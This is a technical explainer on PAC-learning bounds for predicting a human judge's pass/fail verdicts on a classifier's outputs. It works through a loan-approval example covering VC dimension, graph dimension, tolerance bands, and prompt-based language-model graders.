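# How many pass/fail judgements are needed to learn which classifier outputs people accept

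## What is being learned, and what the guarantee says

Learning from pass/fail judgements means using a person's verdicts on some of a classifier's outputs to predict that person's verdicts on the rest. Suppose a bank uses software to approve or refuse loan applications, each described by ten yes/no features, such as whether the applicant has cleared earlier debts and whether there is collateral. A credit officer looks at an application and the software's answer, then marks the answer pass or fail without giving reasons. The officer has no time to check every application, so the bank wants a program that predicts the officer's marks on the rest. The bank needs to know how many marks to collect before it can rely on the predictions.

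The question comes up wherever expert attention is scarce. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, raised it for people who audit a criminal-risk score. A more common case now is the automated grader, a language model that grades another system's outputs. Developers adjust it until its grades match those of human experts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, identify the cost of human grading as one of the main bottlenecks in evaluating language models.

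Advice on how many expert labels to collect is often a rule of thumb. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples, plus 15 to 20 for a final test, but does not derive either number from a target error rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that current practice lacks a formal basis for study design, and works out sample sizes for studies in which a language model rates every item and people rate only some. Kim chooses these sizes for statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect, whereas the bank needs correct predictions on individual applications.

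The framework for that comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which defined what it would take for a machine to acquire, without anyone programming it in, a skill that people have but find hard to describe as a procedure. Valiant's learner could draw on random examples and could also put cases to an "oracle" that answers yes or no, which in a real system "may be a human expert". The credit officer is such an oracle, except that the applications are picked at random rather than by the learner. The theory that grew out of the paper is called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning.

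### The terms, on the loan example

The classifier, g, is the software that sorts the applications. The bank can see its outputs but not how it works. Each application has ten yes/no features, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different applications, and g(x) is the classifier's answer to application x. To make a judgement, the officer looks at one application and the classifier's answer to it, then marks the pair 1 for pass or 0 for fail.

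The officer's marks are given by the acceptability function a, where a(x, y) is 1 if the officer would pass answer y to application x and 0 if not. With 1,024 applications and two possible answers, there are 2,048 pairs, but the officer can only ever see 1,024 of them because the classifier always gives the same answer to the same application. The officer presumably also has a rule f, where f(x) is the answer they would have given to application x. The bank can predict marks without knowing f, as long as it has a good approximation of a.

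*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) already uses a function of this form. It studies a learner that gets one yes/no response per example, telling it whether the true label belongs to a chosen set of labels. As one step, the learner trains a predictor of these responses, which is a function of the example and the question together, much as *a* is a function of the application and the answer. That learner picks its own questions and goes on to recover the true labels, whereas the bank has to take whatever answer the classifier produced and wants only to predict the marks.

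The learner is the algorithm that turns a batch of judgements into a prediction function, h. It picks h from a set of candidate functions called the hypothesis class, H. In the loan example, H could contain every rule that lists some required conditions and predicts a pass when all of them hold, such as "the classifier approved, the applicant has cleared earlier debts, and there is collateral". A number called the VC dimension measures the richness of H, which strongly affects how many judgements the learner needs.

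The error of h is the probability that it mispredicts the officer's mark on a new application. Each type of application counts in proportion to how often it arrives, so a mistake on one common type can add more to the error than mistakes on ten rare ones. Wrongly predicting a pass counts the same as wrongly predicting a fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, define sample complexity as the smallest number of judgements that satisfies the guarantee for the chosen class, error and confidence.

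### The guarantee

In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a function whose error is at most ε. The formula puts one probability inside another, as in the definition that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives:

Pr over samples [ Pr over new cases [ h(x, g(x)) ≠ a(x, g(x)) ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the chance that a fixed h gets the officer's mark wrong on a new application. The outer probability is over the batch of judgements the learner used to produce h, since a different batch would have led to a different h, perhaps a worse one.

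For the loan example, ε is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. If the bank learned 1,000 functions, each from a fresh random batch of applications marked by the officer, on average at least 950 of them would mispredict the officer's mark on no more than 10% of applications. The rest could be arbitrarily bad. In practice the bank learns only one function, and it cannot tell from the guarantee whether that function is one of the bad ones. Taking into account the chance of learning a bad function, the probability that the prediction on the next application is wrong is at most 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145, which is somewhat above ε.

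Neither number can be zero, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a reason for each. To find an exactly correct function, the learner might have to see every possible case, since very rare ones could be anywhere among them. Suppose the officer treats one application in 1,000 unusually. A batch of 100 judgements has about a 90% chance of including no such application (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), but a function that gets them all wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and ε allows for such losses.

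The guarantee includes δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of someone who learns to pick papayas by tasting a few. Although 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, every one in the sample is bad, and the learner concludes that no papaya is tasty. With a sample of five, the chance of this is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A larger sample makes the chance smaller but never zero.

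Valiant's original definition used a single parameter, h (here a number, not a function), to set both limits at 1/h, though Valiant noted that two independent parameters would be more precise. The loan example shows why people now set the limits separately. A failure probability of 0.05 would need h = 20, which would also force the error limit down to 0.05, even if the bank didn't need the extra accuracy. Valiant's definition also allowed only one kind of error. The learned rule could miss some true cases but could never output yes when the right answer was no. Today's version allows both kinds of error.

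The same number of judgements must suffice for every distribution of applications and every acceptability function in the class. In the lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2025) finds this appealing because the user controls the class and can count the sample, but knows little about the distribution. Sutherland also calls it an extremely worst-case notion, and someone who knows more about the distribution may need fewer judgements.

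The guarantee covers only the error rate. Skalse (2023) notes in *VC Theory Overview* that a learner can satisfy the definition without ever proposing the true function, even with unlimited data. The mistakes can also all fall on one group. If 8% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, a function that wrongly predicts the officer's decision for all of them, and for nobody else, has an error of 0.08 and meets the target.

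All this assumes that some function in the class reproduces the officer's marks perfectly, which is called the realizable case. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best function in the class by at most ε. If the best function mispredicts 6% of the officer's marks, an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.10 allows the learner an error of up to 16%.

### What has to hold

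The guarantee requires the bank to collect judgements on applications drawn independently at random from the same distribution on which it will later use the predictions. A batch made up only of complaints or only of refusals breaks this condition, as does a batch from a single branch if the program is to serve all branches. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The distribution can be anything, and the bank doesn't need to know what it is.

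The learner must also have its hypothesis class before it sees the marks. If the class instead contained every possible function, and the officer had marked 200 different applications, then for each of the remaining 824, exactly half of the functions that agree with the marks would predict a pass and half a fail, so the marks would give no information about the unseen applications. Sutherland connects this with Hume's problem of induction: past sunrises do not logically imply another one, and a learner can go beyond its data only by preferring some explanations to others. Choosing the class after seeing the marks causes a subtler version of the same problem, because the learner has in effect searched through all the classes it might have chosen.

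The third condition is a stable judge, one who gives the same mark whenever the same application and answer come up. Servedio observes that if every mark were a fresh coin toss, no predictor of future marks could be useful. Real judges fall somewhere in between. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review 47 code changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. That is a large gap for work that had already passed once, though not all of it is inconsistency, since the reviewers worked without their usual automated checks and on old versions of the code. For a single expert, Chrome for Developers suggests checking consistency by having the person mark a random 10% of the items again a week later,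 without seeing the earlier marks.

Judgements must be stable given only the information the learner can see. A consistent officer may still pass one application and fail another with the same ten features and the same answer because of a covering letter. The learner never sees the letter, so the officer appears inconsistent. Inconsistency and mistaken marks, or noise, do not make learning impossible, but they increase the number of judgements needed.

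### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

A report that "the system is 92% accurate" could refer to any of three quantities. Suppose the classifier answers 1,000 loan applications and gets 800 right, approving people who would repay and refusing those who would not. The officer, who makes some of the same mistakes as the classifier, passes 920 of the answers. The learned function correctly predicts the officer's pass/fail judgement on 950.

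| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | The classifier's answers with the truth | 80% |
| Acceptance rate | The officer's passes with all the answers marked | 92% |
| Accuracy of the prediction | The learned function's predictions with the officer's marks | 95% |

The PAC guarantee covers only the 95%, which is how accurately the learned function predicts the officer's judgements. The function can predict them very well even if the officer passes bad loans, and badly even if the classifier is excellent.

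A high acceptance rate also makes the prediction task look easier than it is. Chrome for Developers warns that an automated judge that always outputs "pass" scores 90% when 90% of the outputs deserve a pass. In the loan example, a function that always predicts a pass has an error of 0.08, which meets the target of 0.10, but it catches none of the 80 answers per 1,000 applications that the officer would fail. The bank should therefore consider how rare the less common verdict is when choosing ε. At ε = 0.04, a function that meets the target makes at most 40 mistakes per 1,000, so it must catch at least 40 of the 80 failures.

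*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compares an automated grader with human raters. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers that the language model GPT-4o gave. The grader accepted 62.1% of the same answers and agreed with the raters on 88.3%. A grader that accepted everything would have agreed on 72.0%, so the real one did 16.3 percentage points better. It rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, often because the answer was correct but underspecified. It accepted an answer that they rejected in only 0.9% of cases. Acceptance is close to accuracy here because the raters had the official answer to each question, whereas a credit officer has no official answers to check against.

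Acceptance can differ widely from correctness when judges apply standards of their own. METR's four maintainers also reviewed 296 code changes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions by running software tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, even after METR had scaled it up to allow for the 68% baseline on human work. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but fell short of the project's standards of style and quality. A learner trained on the test results, however many it had, would have been learning which changes pass the tests rather than which ones the maintainers accept.

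## What a pass or a fail reveals about the judge's own rule

To work out from a mark what the officer would have answered, the bank needs an assumption about how the officer decides. Telukunta and Nadendla, writing about auditors of a criminal-risk score, assume that the judge privately forms an answer and compares the classifier's answer with it. The judge passes the output if the two are close enough:

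a(x, y) = 1 if the distance between y and f(x) is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

In the loan example, no answer lies between approve and refuse, so τ is 0 and the officer passes an answer only if it is the one they would have given.

### Two answers: every mark gives a label for f

With only two answers, a fail is as informative as a pass. If the officer rejects a refusal, they must have wanted to approve.

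| Classifier's answer | Officer's mark | Officer's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Pass | Approve |
| Approve | Fail | Refuse |
| Refuse | Pass | Refuse |
| Refuse | Fail | Approve |

A bank with 200 marks therefore has 200 applications labelled with the officer's own decisions. It can run any standard learning algorithm on these labelled applications to estimate f, then predict a pass wherever the estimate agrees with the classifier. The prediction is wrong exactly where the estimate differs from f, so predicting marks and estimating f have the same error, and the same ε and δ apply to both. Each mistaken mark produces one mistaken label, so the noise rate is also the same.

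The estimate of f also covers the 1,024 pairs that the officer never sees, which matters if the bank later replaces the classifier.

### A visible classifier does not raise the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. If the learner can see the classifier's answers, the marks are no harder to learn than the officer's own rule, however complicated the classifier is.

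To prove this, let F be the class of candidate rules for f, and write 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Take any m applications. Each rule in F gives them a string of m answers. The mark equals the rule's answer where the classifier approves and is the opposite where it refuses, so the string of marks is the string of answers with the refused positions flipped. These positions are the same for every rule in F because the classifier is fixed. Flipping them again restores the answers, so different strings of answers produce different strings of marks. F therefore gives as many strings of marks as strings of answers, and it gives all 2ᵐ strings of marks exactly when it gives all 2ᵐ strings of answers. Hence the two VC dimensions are equal.

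For instance, suppose the classifier approves one application and refuses another, and the rules in F can produce 00, 01 or 10 but not 11. The marks are then 01, 00 or 11, so one pattern is still missing, but it is now 10. *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) states the same fact without proof, for a class in which each rule is replaced by the set of points where it differs from a fixed function.

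The proof allows any classifier, even a neural network with billions of weights, but the learner must use the classifier's answers as well as the marks. Suppose the officer approves whenever there is collateral, while the classifier follows a complicated rule. As a function of the ten features alone, the marks are as complicated as the classifier, so no one-feature rule fits them. The bank can recover labels for f by combining each mark with the classifier's answer, and a one-feature rule fits those labels perfectly.

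### When the classifier's answers are hidden

Now suppose the vendor shows the software's answers only to the officer, and the bank receives each application with a mark but no answer. The bank has to predict from the application alone whether f(x) = g(x), without knowing either rule. If g comes from a class G, the VC dimension can rise, but a counting argument limits the increase.

The growth function of a class is the largest number of different strings it can produce on m points. One string from F and one from G together determine the string of marks, so the growth function of the marks is at most the product of the other two. Sauer's lemma, a standard result, says that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)ᵈ strings on m ≥ d points. If the class of possible marks shatters m applications, all 2ᵐ strings must occur, so

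2ᵐ ≤ (em/d_F)^(d_F) × (em/d_G)^(d_G)

where d_F and d_G are the VC dimensions of F and G. Let D be their sum. For a given D, the right-hand side is largest when the two dimensions are equal, and then the inequality becomes m/D ≤ log₂(2e·m/D). This fails once m/D passes about 4.67. The VC dimension of the marks is therefore at most about 4.67 times the sum of the other two. The same fact appears in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) for two rules from one class, with a factor of 10 on that class's dimension. For marks that depend on h hidden rules, *The VC-Dimension of Queries and Selectivity Estimation Through Sampling* (2011) uses similar counting to bound the dimension of unions and intersections of h sets by 3dh log(dh).

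The true increase is often smaller than the bound. Suppose the officer approves when an applicant has at least s of the ten features, and the classifier approves when the applicant has at least t. Each class of rules has VC dimension 1. The officer fails the classifier's decisions on applications whose count falls between the two thresholds, and such intervals have dimension 2, while the bound is 9. Intervals can pick out any subset of two different counts, but with three counts they can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one.

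For large classes, the disagreements between pairs of rules must have a higher VC dimension than the class itself. *VC dimension and a union theorem for set systems* (2018) reports a theorem by Dvir and Moran that if these disagreements have VC dimension d, the class is at most about as large as the largest classes of dimension d/2. So on a large enough domain, a class as large as its dimension permits must have disagreements with at least twice that dimension.

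Hidden answers also make f impossible to identify. If the officer fails every applicant with four or five features, the officer's threshold may be 4 and the classifier's 6, or the other way round. Both explanations predict the same marks for every applicant, so more marks can't show which is correct.

The bank avoids most of this if it can see the answers while it collects judgements, even if it can't see them later, for example because it wants a prediction before paying the vendor for an answer. It can then learn g from the answers, which takes none of the officer's time, and f from the marks. The combined prediction is wrong only if the estimate of g or f is wrong, so errors of 0.01 for g and 0.09 for f meet the target of 0.10.

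### More than two answers

Suppose instead that the software gives each applicant a risk score from 1 to 10, and the officer passes only the exact score they would have given. A pass still reveals f(x). A fail rules out one score, leaving K − 1 of the K possible scores. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) gives the example of a defendant whom a risk tool scores 8. Someone who rejects the 8 may have any of the other nine scores in mind. If all ten were equally likely beforehand, a pass would give 3.32 bits of information about the person's score (log₂ 10) and a fail only 0.15 (log₂(10/9)).

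Some facts about f can still be learned despite this loss. The proportion of scores the judge agrees with is simply the proportion passed. But the marks give only a range for how many of the people the judge would score 8 also get an 8 from the tool, because the judge might have given an 8 wherever they rejected a different score. Suppose the tool gives an 8 to 10% of people and the judge passes four-fifths of these, so the two agree on an 8 for 8% of everyone. Suppose the judge also rejects some other score for a further 27% of everyone. Anywhere from none to all of that 27% might be people the judge would score 8, so the answer lies between 23% (8/35) and 100%. Telukunta and Nadendla's lower bound is looser, at 8% here, because it counts everyone to whom the tool gave another score, even where the judge agreed with that score.

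Predicting the marks, however, is still a yes/no problem. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) show in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle* that the graph dimension of the class of rules determines its difficulty. For each rule f, they define a function of an input and an answer that equals 1 when f gives that answer to that input. This is the acceptability function of a judge who follows f with zero tolerance. The VC dimension of these functions equals the graph dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that can be assigned reference answers such that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some rule in the class matches the reference answers on one part and misses all of them on the other.

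The two dimensions are equal because a shattered set of input–answer pairs cannot contain the same input with two different answers. A rule gives only one answer per input, so the two pairs could never both pass. The set therefore has one reference answer for each of its inputs, and a pass means that the rule's answer matches the reference answer.

In the bank's case the reference answers are the classifier's, so the graph dimension describes the worst classifier the bank could have. With two possible answers, all classifiers give the same dimension, as the flipping argument showed, but with ten the dimension can differ between classifiers. If the officer never gives a 10 and the classifier always does, every mark is a fail, so the marks are perfectly predictable but carry no information about which of the other nine scores the officer would choose.

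To see how much harder this is than learning f from the officer's actual scores, we can compare it with Daniely and colleagues' lower bound for that task, which is based on the Natarajan dimension. This dimension is defined like the graph dimension, except that the rules must switch between two fixed answers at each input. The graph dimension is at least as large as the Natarajan dimension and at most 4.67 log₂ K times as large, or about 15.5 times for ten scores.

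When there are very many possible answers, the gap between learning from answers and learning from marks can be very large. An officer might have a secret list of special applications, answering "ordinary" for any application off the list and reciting the whole list for any application on it. A learner who hears these answers can predict "ordinary" until it hears the list, and then it knows the officer's whole rule. If special applications make up more than 10% of arrivals, the chance of seeing none in 29 applications is below 5%, so 29 answers suffice for the bank's usual ε and δ. If the classifier instead always answers "ordinary" and the learner sees only marks, each mark shows only whether one application is on the list. Any subset of the 1,024 applications could be the list, so the graph dimension is 1,024, and marks on some applications give no information about the others.

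With infinitely many answers, the graph dimension can be infinite even for a class that is learnable from full answers. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues) credits Natarajan with finding such a class and proves that a different quantity, the DS dimension, determines which classes are learnable. But a large number of answers does not by itself make the graph dimension large. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2021) studies rules that choose committees from voters' ballots. The number of possible outcomes is doubly exponential, yet the graph dimension grows only polynomially with the number of candidates and the committee size.

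### Recovering the judge's answers

With a fixed classifier and more than two possible answers, the bank may be unable to determine f however many marks it collects. The same application always gets the same score, so an officer who rejects an 8 will reject it again, leaving the same nine candidates. *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning* (2020) describes a condition, due to Liu and Dietterich, under which a learner can recover true labels from sets of candidates. The condition is that no wrong label appears with the true one every time. A fixed classifier violates it at every failed application, because the same eight wrong scores appear with the officer's own each time.

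Only the hypothesis class can then narrow down the candidates. If the bank knows that the officer adds one point of risk for each of certain features, passes on other applications may show which features count, and therefore what this score is. Without such a link between applications, many different sets of labels fit the data equally well, and *Disambiguation of weak supervision with exponential convergence rates* (2021) calls this problem ill-posed.

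A learner has an advantage if it can choose which answer the judge sees. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that guesses a label for each random example and finds out only whether the guess was right. A random guess among K labels is right once in K tries on average, so random guessing needs about K judgements for each correct label it obtains. The paper's algorithm first learns a list of about K/2 candidates for each input, then guesses only within the list, and keeps halving it until one label is left.

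For some classes, though, the number of judgements needed must grow in proportion to K. If the officer's scores on other applications rule out none of the ten possible scores for a given application, each wrong guess there eliminates only one. Hanneke and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the bandit DS dimension, adds up the alternatives for each application, nine in this case, whereas the DS dimension counts each application once.

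Broader questions, like those Hutton and colleagues study, would help. Telling ten scores apart can take nine questions of the form "is it 8?" but needs at most four of the form "is it above 5?". No number of questions can tell two scores apart if every permitted question has the same answer for both. To use either method, the bank would have to show the officer scores that the classifier did not give.

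### Numerical answers and tolerance

If the officer accepts any score within one point of their own, a passed 8 leaves three candidates (7, 8 and 9) and a failed 8 leaves seven, so even a pass no longer gives an exact label. Predicting the marks remains manageable, because each mark shows whether f(x) lies in a certain set. For any family of such sets, Hutton and colleagues bound the VC dimension of the responses by a constant times the Natarajan dimension times log₂ K.

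That bound is useless when the answers are real numbers and K is infinite. Suppose the software proposes a loan amount and the officer passes anything within £1,000 of their own figure. If the officer passes £10,000, their figure is between £9,000 and £11,000. If they fail it, the software learns that their figure is outside that range, but not whether the proposal was too high or too low.

If the officer's figure is a weighted sum of the ten features plus a constant, the acceptable pairs of application and amount form a band around a flat surface. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows that bands in n dimensions have a VC dimension between 2n + 1 and 2n + 3, compared with n + 1 for a single flat boundary. Ten features and an amount make 11 coordinates, so the VC dimension of the marks is at most 25. This bound covers bands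 of every width, so the bank doesn't need to know τ in advance. If the officer applies several linear limits at once, the acceptable region has more sides. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension for k limits in d dimensions, which grows as d·k·log k.

For other classes of rules, *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph dimension with a margin γ, in which a rule must either match the reference value exactly or miss it by more than γ. When γ = τ, exact matches pass and these misses fail, so the VC dimension of the pass/fail marks is at least as large as the graph dimension. It may be larger, since a pass does not require an exact match.

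The theory built on this dimension applies to learners that see the true values. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, count an error whenever a prediction is off by more than γ. They fit three rules to separate samples and take the median prediction. The number of examples this method needs to bring the average error down to ε is proportional to the γ-graph dimension divided by ε. The bank could do the same if the officer wrote down amounts. A prediction within £100 of the officer's figure gives the wrong mark only if the software's proposal is roughly £900 to £1,100 away from that figure.

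### When the judge is not comparing

Many judges accept several answers. A software maintainer reviewing a code change rarely has one patch in mind, and a credit officer may accept either decision on a borderline application. Research on right/wrong feedback mostly leaves out this case. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) relies on each example having a single correct label, and contrasts this with the general case where each label has its own loss. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate their model with patients who each respond to exactly one drug, an assumption they say they make for simplicity.

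If the officer would pass either answer on borderline applications, the conversion table records the classifier's answer as the officer's own. The converted labels still reproduce the officer's marks on this classifier's outputs. But they copy the classifier's quirks on every borderline case, so a class of simple rules that contains the officer's real policy may not fit the labels. The estimate will also wrongly predict that the officer would fail the opposite answer.

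A lopsided tolerance does less harm. Suppose the officer accepts a loan amount up to £500 above their own figure or up to £2,000 below it. The acceptable amounts still form a band, and the learner can predict the marks just as well. But the middle of the band is £750 below the officer's figure, so a bank that takes the middle as f will be wrong by £750 every time.

Other judges have no answer of their own to compare with the classifier's output. Telukunta and Nadendla's 2023 paper concerns patients and donors who cannot tell from the medical data whether a surgeon should accept a kidney, but can object to a decision. Its formal model nevertheless gives each a private answer. Seeing the output can also change what the judge thinks. Telukunta and Nadendla's earlier paper lists anchoring, the pull of a number the judge has just seen, among the biases that f is supposed to capture. But an anchored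 judge's answer depends on the classifier's output, so a function of the application alone cannot capture anchoring.

The bank can test the comparison model by showing the officer both answers to the same application, some weeks apart. If the model holds, the officer passes exactly one of them. If the officer often passes both or neither, the bank should drop f and choose a hypothesis class for a directly, which may have to be much richer. For example, with ten scores and zero tolerance, the comparison model allows ten possible sets of accepted scores for each application, one for each score the officer might have in mind. If the officer can accept any set of scores, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets.

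## Choosing the candidate rules and measuring how rich they are

Once the bank has turned the marks into the officer's own decisions, the learner needs a class of candidate rules to fit to them. A small class needs few judgements but may contain no good rule. Suppose the officer approves anyone who has cleared earlier debts or has collateral, while the learner can use only lists of required conditions, which cannot express "or". If each feature is present in half of the applications, independently of the others, every list is wrong on at least 25% of them, however many judgements the learner has. For instance, requiring cleared debts wrongly refuses the quarter of applicants who have only collateral.

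In *Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet splits a learner's excess error into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule in the class. The estimation error is the gap between that rule and the one the learner picks, and only this part depends on the data. A richer class reduces the approximation error but usually needs more judgements to keep the estimation error down, so the bank needs a way to measure richness.

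### Shattering: three worked cases

To show that a class has VC dimension d, we have to find one set of d points that it shatters (can label in every possible way) and prove that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. Suppose the officer approves applicants who have at least s of the ten features. An applicant with five features is approved if s = 5 and refused if s = 6, so the class shatters one point. It can't shatter two points, because no threshold approves the applicant with fewer features (say, three) and refuses the one with more (say, seven), and two applicants with equal counts always get the same answer.

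If the officer approves counts from s to t, the candidate rules are **intervals**, which have dimension 2 because no interval contains the smallest and largest of three counts without the middle one. The intervals on which two thresholds disagree have dimension 2 for the same reason.

**A linear rule on ten features (11).** A linear rule adds a constant to the weights of the features an applicant has, and approves if the total is positive. It can produce any combination of approvals and refusals for eleven applicants, one with no features and ten who each have a different single feature. The constant alone decides the first applicant, with +1 to approve or −1 to refuse. A weight of +2 or −2 on each feature then decides the applicant who has that feature, whichever constant was chosen.

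Linear rules on ten features cannot produce every pass/fail labelling of twelve points. By Radon's theorem, any twelve points in ten dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the sets of all weighted averages of their points) share a point. A rule that approved one whole group and refused the other would have to give the shared point a total that was both positive and not positive. For n features, the VC dimension is n + 1, as *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (2025) states.

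Within a shattered set, marks on some applications give no information about the others, just as with the class of every possible function. Suppose a class shatters 2m equally common applications, the officer has marked m of them, and all patterns of answers are equally likely. The learner's average error is then at least a quarter. Sutherland uses this to prove that every learner has some case in which, with probability at least 1/7, its error exceeds 1/8. No learner can therefore PAC-learn a class of infinite VC dimension. Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable.

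The VC dimension measures the variety within a class, not the complexity of each rule, so a class containing only one neural network has dimension 0 even if that network has a billion weights. The dimension can also differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites a family of rules with one parameter, the sign of sin(ax), whose VC dimension is infinite. Sutherland points out that the theory has no objective notion of a simple rule and can't be used to determine which class is a good one. The bank has to know something about credit officers to choose a good class.

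### Counting conjunctions and trees

A class that shatters d points must contain at least 2ᵈ rules, so the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|. The simplest sample-size bounds for finite classes use the natural logarithm, ln|H|. Because the classifier's answers are visible, there are as many rules for the marks as for the officer's decisions.

A conjunction is a list of conditions that must all hold. For each of the ten features, it can require the feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.0. An eleventh feature would triple the number of conjunctions but add only 1.1 to the logarithm.

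Counting shows that the VC dimension of conjunctions is at most 15, but it is actually 10. Suppose ten applicants each lack a different feature and have the other nine. Requiring a feature refuses only the applicant who lacks it, so a conjunction can refuse any subset of the ten by requiring the features they lack. No set of eleven applicants can be shattered. If one could, then for each applicant there would be a conjunction that refuses only them, and it would contain a condition that they fail and the other ten meet. Since there are eleven such conditions and only ten features, two of the conditions must concern the same feature. These two cannot be identical, because each applicant fails their own condition and meets everyone else's, and they cannot be opposites, because the other nine applicants meet both.

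A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the result determines which feature it tests next. It can express "cleared debts or collateral" with two tests. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) reports an exact result by Yıldız for trees with a single test. On ℓ yes/no features, these trees have a VC dimension of log₂(ℓ + 1), rounded down, plus 1, which is 4 for ten features.

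For larger trees, the known results give a range for the VC dimension. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) restates Mansour's result that the VC dimension of trees with k questions on n yes/no features is between a constant multiple of k and a constant multiple of k log n.

Published constants can give bounds that are far too loose for a particular problem. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) bounds the dimension of trees of height h by 10 × 2ʰ × (h + log₂ n). For trees that use at most three of the ten questions for each applicant, this gives 505. But such a tree has at most seven questions, each with ten options, and eight final answers, each with two. There are at most 10⁷ × 2⁸ = 2.56 billion such trees, and the dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number, so it is at most 31. It is at least 8, because three questions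 can sort eight applicants into eight groups.

### Neural networks

The VC dimension of a neural network depends on its size and on the function that each unit applies. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) proves that the dimension is finite for a very broad family of networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if every unit outputs only +1 or −1, the dimension grows no faster than p log p, where p is the number of weights and constants.

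A network's dimension also depends on its number of layers. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* cites a result that, for some ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, the dimension grows at least as fast as WL log(W/L). *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound proportional to L²W ln(2W) for a family that includes ReLU networks.

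*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) quotes a bound by Baum and Haussler that we can apply to the loan example. For one hidden layer of k threshold units on n features, the bound is 2p log₂(ep), where p = kn + 2k + 1. With ten features and five units, p is 61 and the bound is 899. With six units the bound is 1,114, which is no use to the bank because it exceeds the number of different applications.

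Skalse notes that bounds of this kind require far more data than networks need in practice, because they cover even the hardest function a network could express. Many networks have more parameters than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet predict well on natural data. A network may therefore predict the officer's decisions well, but a bound based on its VC dimension is unlikely to guarantee this from a realistic number of judgements.

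### A language-model grader as a class of prompts

If the bank uses a language model as a grader and keeps its weights fixed, the bank chooses only the prompt. Each prompt defines one rule, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Twenty prompts written in advance give at most 20 rules, and ln 20 is about 3.0.

Automated prompt search covers far more candidates. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, and the logarithm of that number is 50 × ln 100,000 ≈ 576. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this count for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper's classifiers need a separate prompt for each image category, so the logarithm is also multiplied by the number of categories.

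| Class of rules for the loan example | Number of rules | Natural log | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least s of ten features | 12 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 20 fixed prompts | 20 | 3.0 | at most 4 |
| One-question trees | 22 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Count between s and t | 67 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Conjunctions | 59,049 | 11.0 | 10 |
| Trees asking at most three questions per applicant | at most 2.56 billion | at most 21.7 | 8 to 31 |
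| All 50-token prompts | at most 10²⁵⁰ | at most 576 | at most 830 |
| Every function of ten features | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 710 | 1,024 |

By this count, searching all 50-token prompts is almost as permissive as allowing every possible function of the ten features. The set of distinct rules may be much smaller, since many prompts produce the same answers.

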